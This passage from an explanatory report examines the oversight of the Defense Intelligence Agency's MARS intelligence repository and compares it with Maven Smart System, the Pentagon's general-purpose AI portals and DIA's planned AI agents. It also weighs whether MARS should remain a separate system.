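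GAO's one recommendation was that the director of national intelligence, together with the defense secretary, ensure that DIA wrote a comprehensive plan. The plan was to cover when DIA would involve each group, how feedback would affect priorities, and how the agency would monitor engagement and measure satisfaction. ODNI and the Defense Department agreed. DIA issued a detailed plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO's closing note describes the plan's contents but not its results, so the closure is good evidence that DIA produced the missing plan but weaker evidence that users gained more influence.

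### Oversight behind classification

DIA's inspector general, who audits the agency from within, has checked whether the MARS data environment followed the agency's information security policies. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which covers October 2021 to March 2022, describes this check as part of an annual security evaluation, and the results are classified.

The office also issued a full audit of MARS on September 26, 2022. It sought to determine whether the program would maintain and structure its data to meet both mission needs and security requirements, which bears directly on the problems of data standards and quality control that GAO had raised. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2022 puts the findings and recommendations in a classified addendum. In the same public report, the office criticized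 DIA's management of open-source intelligence, so it does not withhold every unfavorable result. But the secrecy around the MARS audit does not indicate either success or failure.

In November 2023, eight members of the audit team received an award for excellence from the council of federal inspectors general. The award reflects well on the audit but is not evidence of what the team found. By March 2024, the office was also auditing DIA's efforts to adopt artificial intelligence for collecting and analyzing intelligence. Its public description of that work does not name MARS.

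Congress's clearest public action on the program remains its 2019 request for GAO's review. GAO sent its report to the armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers and to their defense appropriations subcommittees, so the members who authorize and fund DIA's work had its warnings by the end of 2020. Their response is much harder to follow because the intelligence committees do much of their work in closed sessions and classified annexes. If a public committee report leaves out MARS, members may be satisfied with the program, worried about it or paying it no attention.

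## MARS among the AI systems of US defense intelligence

While DIA was building MARS, the Pentagon adopted two other kinds of system that help people find and use intelligence. One kind, of which Maven Smart System is the main example, combines live data so that commanders can run operations from a single screen. The other is the general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can answer questions and summarize documents on almost any subject. Both overlap with what DIA has promised MARS will do. In May 2026, a senior Trump administration official raised the possibility of canceling MARS.

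### Repository, operations platform and general-purpose model

MARS is mainly a repository of authoritative records, while Maven Smart System is a tool for running operations. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, and Palantir is its main software supplier. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video for possible targets and mark each with a yellow box on the screen. The user can select a target, see which weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Maven also draws on troop records and supply data, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

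The Pentagon offers general-purpose models through a portal called GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). DIA also has a classified chatbot, ChatDIA, which it deployed in fall 2025 and expanded that December, according to Executive Gov. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent is a model that also carries out a series of steps, such as searching several databases, comparing the results and drafting a report.

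### A hypothetical question: has the air-defense unit moved?

Suppose a planner is preparing a flight past the imaginary airfield and needs to know whether the nearest threat, an air-defense battery with one radar and six launchers, has moved. No public source describes anyone using the three kinds of system together as in this hypothetical example.

MARS could supply the battery's identity, parent unit, equipment and home base. If the record also included past activity, the planner might learn that the battery leaves every spring for an exercise. But the recorded location could be weeks old, so the planner would need to check its date.

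Maven's models might mark six vehicles in a drone's live video as possible launchers, at a site 40 kilometers north of the base. That would be more useful for today's flight than the old location, but it would not prove that the battery had moved, because the vehicles might belong to another unit or be decoys. The planner could compare them with the MARS record, and six launchers with the right kind of radar would make a match more likely.

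A general-purpose model could read a month of reports in several languages and pick out those that mention the battery. It might detect that a report of the battery's departure is older than the last photograph of it at the base and so can't explain the new sighting. An agent could run the searches itself and draft a note for the analyst. Either could misread a report or miss one it had no permission to open, so the analyst would need to see the sources.

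The responsible producer would still have to decide whether to change the record. Until the producer changed it, a targeting tool that relied on MARS would show the battery at its old base, while Maven showed launchers at the new site. Connecting the systems would help the planner only if each location came with its date and source.

### What changed in 2026

Maven grew quickly during the US war with Iran. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on September 22 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps extended access across its organizations from October 1, and a person familiar with the work told Vincent that this covered unclassified,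 secret and top-secret versions. By contrast, the most recent public statement about MARS and SIPRNet was DIA's 2024 forecast that approval was close.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures do not show how much Maven contributed to that pace, or how many of the targets were the right ones.

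Stanley also said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data, as Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). There is no public evidence that MARS or MIDB was one of them. Maven has spread well beyond targeting, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, readiness, budgeting and the disposition of forces among its newer uses. Stanley's office has since become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders, and outside experts have urged it to publish as much about its work as it used to, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

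DIA was meanwhile building its own AI platform. On August 12, 2026, its chief AI officer, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, said that the agency was in the middle of a 90-day sprint to create an "AI enterprise platform service", a shared set of AI tools for the whole agency (DefenseScoop, *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations*, 2026). The project includes ChatDIA, a gateway to AI tools. The 90 days would have ended around November 10 at the latest, but there is no public confirmation that DIA has finished the platform.

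The agency is also adopting the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The owner of a database sets up a service that lists, in a standard form, what a model can request from it. The model sends a request and the service returns the data. Linking 5 AI applications to 20 databases could take 100 connectors without a standard, but takes 25 with one, because each application and each database needs only a single connector. The protocol does not make the data correct, and DIA would still have to control which records each user's model may open.

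| System or function | Status | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Deployed, with more than 100,000 users | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on GenAI.mil | Deployed | August 2026 |
| ChatDIA | Deployed as a classified chatbot | Since fall 2025 |
| DIA's enterprise AI platform | Under construction | August 2026 |
| MCP access to DIA's data | In development | August 2026 |
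| DIA agents | Planned, possibly within a year | August 2026 |
| DIA agents that work with other agents | Planned, in two to five years | August 2026 |

As an example of agents working together, Kinney described a combatant command where an agent that manages intelligence collection communicates with others that handle operations, logistics and planning. Kinney said a person must always stay in the loop where mistakes are irreversible, as in firing weapons. DIA intends to try agents on older data before giving them specific missions, according to Edwards (2026) in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*.

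Executive Gov reported that the House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models (the most capable AI models available) for intelligence collection and cyber operations. The committee had approved the bill by late July 2026, and there is no public confirmation of any later step.

### Whether MARS connects to the newer systems

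No public source says that MARS connects to Maven or to DIA's new AI platform, or that either will take over MARS's functions. Connections may exist on classified networks. Maven's users need information about foreign forces, so a link with MARS would make sense, but this is an inference.

The closest public evidence concerns MIDB, the old database. An undated Palantir brochure for AIDP, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources, lists MIDB and Maven among the systems the platform works with. Palantir's software can therefore probably handle MIDB data, but the brochure does not show that Maven uses that data or that anyone has made the same connection to MARS.

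Kinney also said at a conference in August 2026 that DIA was working to "MCP certain legacy datasets", according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. Kinney did not name MIDB or MARS, but MIDB is an obvious candidate, and records that DIA has moved into MARS might also count.

### The case that better models make MARS more valuable

A model that can process thousands of reports still needs a way to match each report to the right airfield and determine which sources are credible. On this view, MARS becomes more useful as models improve, because a well-tagged repository gives them reliable data.

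In remarks published in June 2026, DIA's chief information officer, E.P. Mathew, called for a move from application-centric systems, in which each program keeps its own data, to data-centric ones, in which many programs share data under common rules. DIA would tag, catalog and encrypt each data set, and a central policy would determine who could use it. Mathew said an organization "cannot do AI unless you do data correctly", according to DefenseScoop's *How the Defense Intelligence Agency is fast-tracking data and AI modernization*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT.

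Mathew's plan also includes entity resolution, the matching step that MARS needs to link new reports to the right records. The article does not mention MARS, so the resemblance between Mathew's plan and the MARS data environment does not prove that DIA will build one on the other. The article also expands MCP as "Modular Component Platform", while Kinney uses it for the Model Context Protocol. Either DIA has two projects with the same initials or the article has the wrong name.

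The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has reached a similar view. Its chief AI officer, Michelle Aten, said the agency was setting common data standards so that data would not hold up new AI tools, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*.

Models also change faster than databases. In September 2026, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Changing suppliers does not change the facts in the records, such as the length of an airfield's runway, so new models can use the same records if these are kept separate from the models. MIDB has outlasted several generations of software, which supports this argument, although it also shows how hard it is to get rid of an old database.

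The pace of war is another reason to invest in the records. Greg Ryckman, a deputy director at DIA, said that intelligence organizations now have to deliver accurate assessments much faster because AI increasingly supports targeting for long-range weapons (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*). At 340 targets a day, staff would have little time to investigate a doubtful address like the one in Belgrade. Agents could help with the checking, but they could also make it circular. If one agent updated a record from a Maven detection and another then used that record to confirm the detection, the confirmation would add no new evidence.

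All of this makes a strong case for a trusted repository but a weaker one for MARS, because outsiders cannot tell how accurate or well tagged MARS records are, and DIA could keep such records in another system.

### The case for relying on a broader platform

The opposing view is that a platform like Maven can store data, display it and run AI on it, so the department does not need a separate application for foundational military intelligence. Maven already has many more uses than it started with, and each new user makes it more convenient to add the next data set.

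In connection with the Palantir protest, the senior official told Axios that DIA, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth or the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, could cancel MARS and "fundamentally reimagine the program" because AI had advanced so much since 2018. The official did not say that anyone had decided to do so, and did not name Maven as a replacement. Maven would still be a natural candidate, since Palantir supplies it and wants the MARS work.

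It is unclear how the protest ended. GAO, which also rules on contract disputes, dismissed a Palantir protest against a GSA-run solicitation, according to its listing *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026), posted on June 3. The official's mention of GSA suggests that this could be the MARS case, but the listing does not name the program or give a reason for the dismissal. GAO sometimes dismisses a protest because the agency has agreed to reconsider, so a dismissal would not necessarily mean that Palantir lost.

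Palantir has had more visible success against other DIA projects. On July 24, 2026, the agency withdrew its solicitation for ASTRA, a custom AI platform for intelligence analysis, after Palantir protested. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* reports that DIA had withdrawn another project, Prometheus, after a similar protest the year before. Palantir relies on a 1994 law under which agencies must, wherever practicable, write requirements that commercial products can meet. Neither project is known to be part of MARS, but the withdrawals suggest that DIA may find it harder to defend custom software.

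Pentagon policy also favors Palantir. Wakeman reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) that an August 2026 memo ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software. DIA may also have fewer people to build its own systems. Mathew said about 22 percent of the agency's specialized network and software engineers had left in a recent reorganization.

Still, replacing tools that analyze data is easier than replacing a database that hundreds of other systems treat as official. The new platform would need rules about who may write each record, and all those systems would need to be reconnected and tested again soon after their move from MIDB. Depending on one supplier for both the records and the operations software could also make switching suppliers expensive. Mathew said DIA chose a modular approach partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

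DIA could keep the records and the rules for writing them while analysts do most of their work in Maven or ChatDIA. Many people already see MIDB's contents only through other tools, so the change would be smaller for them than it sounds. The MARS screens would become less important, but the repository behind them would still be necessary. No official has publicly proposed this arrangement, but it would fit both Mathew's case for shared data and Maven's growth.
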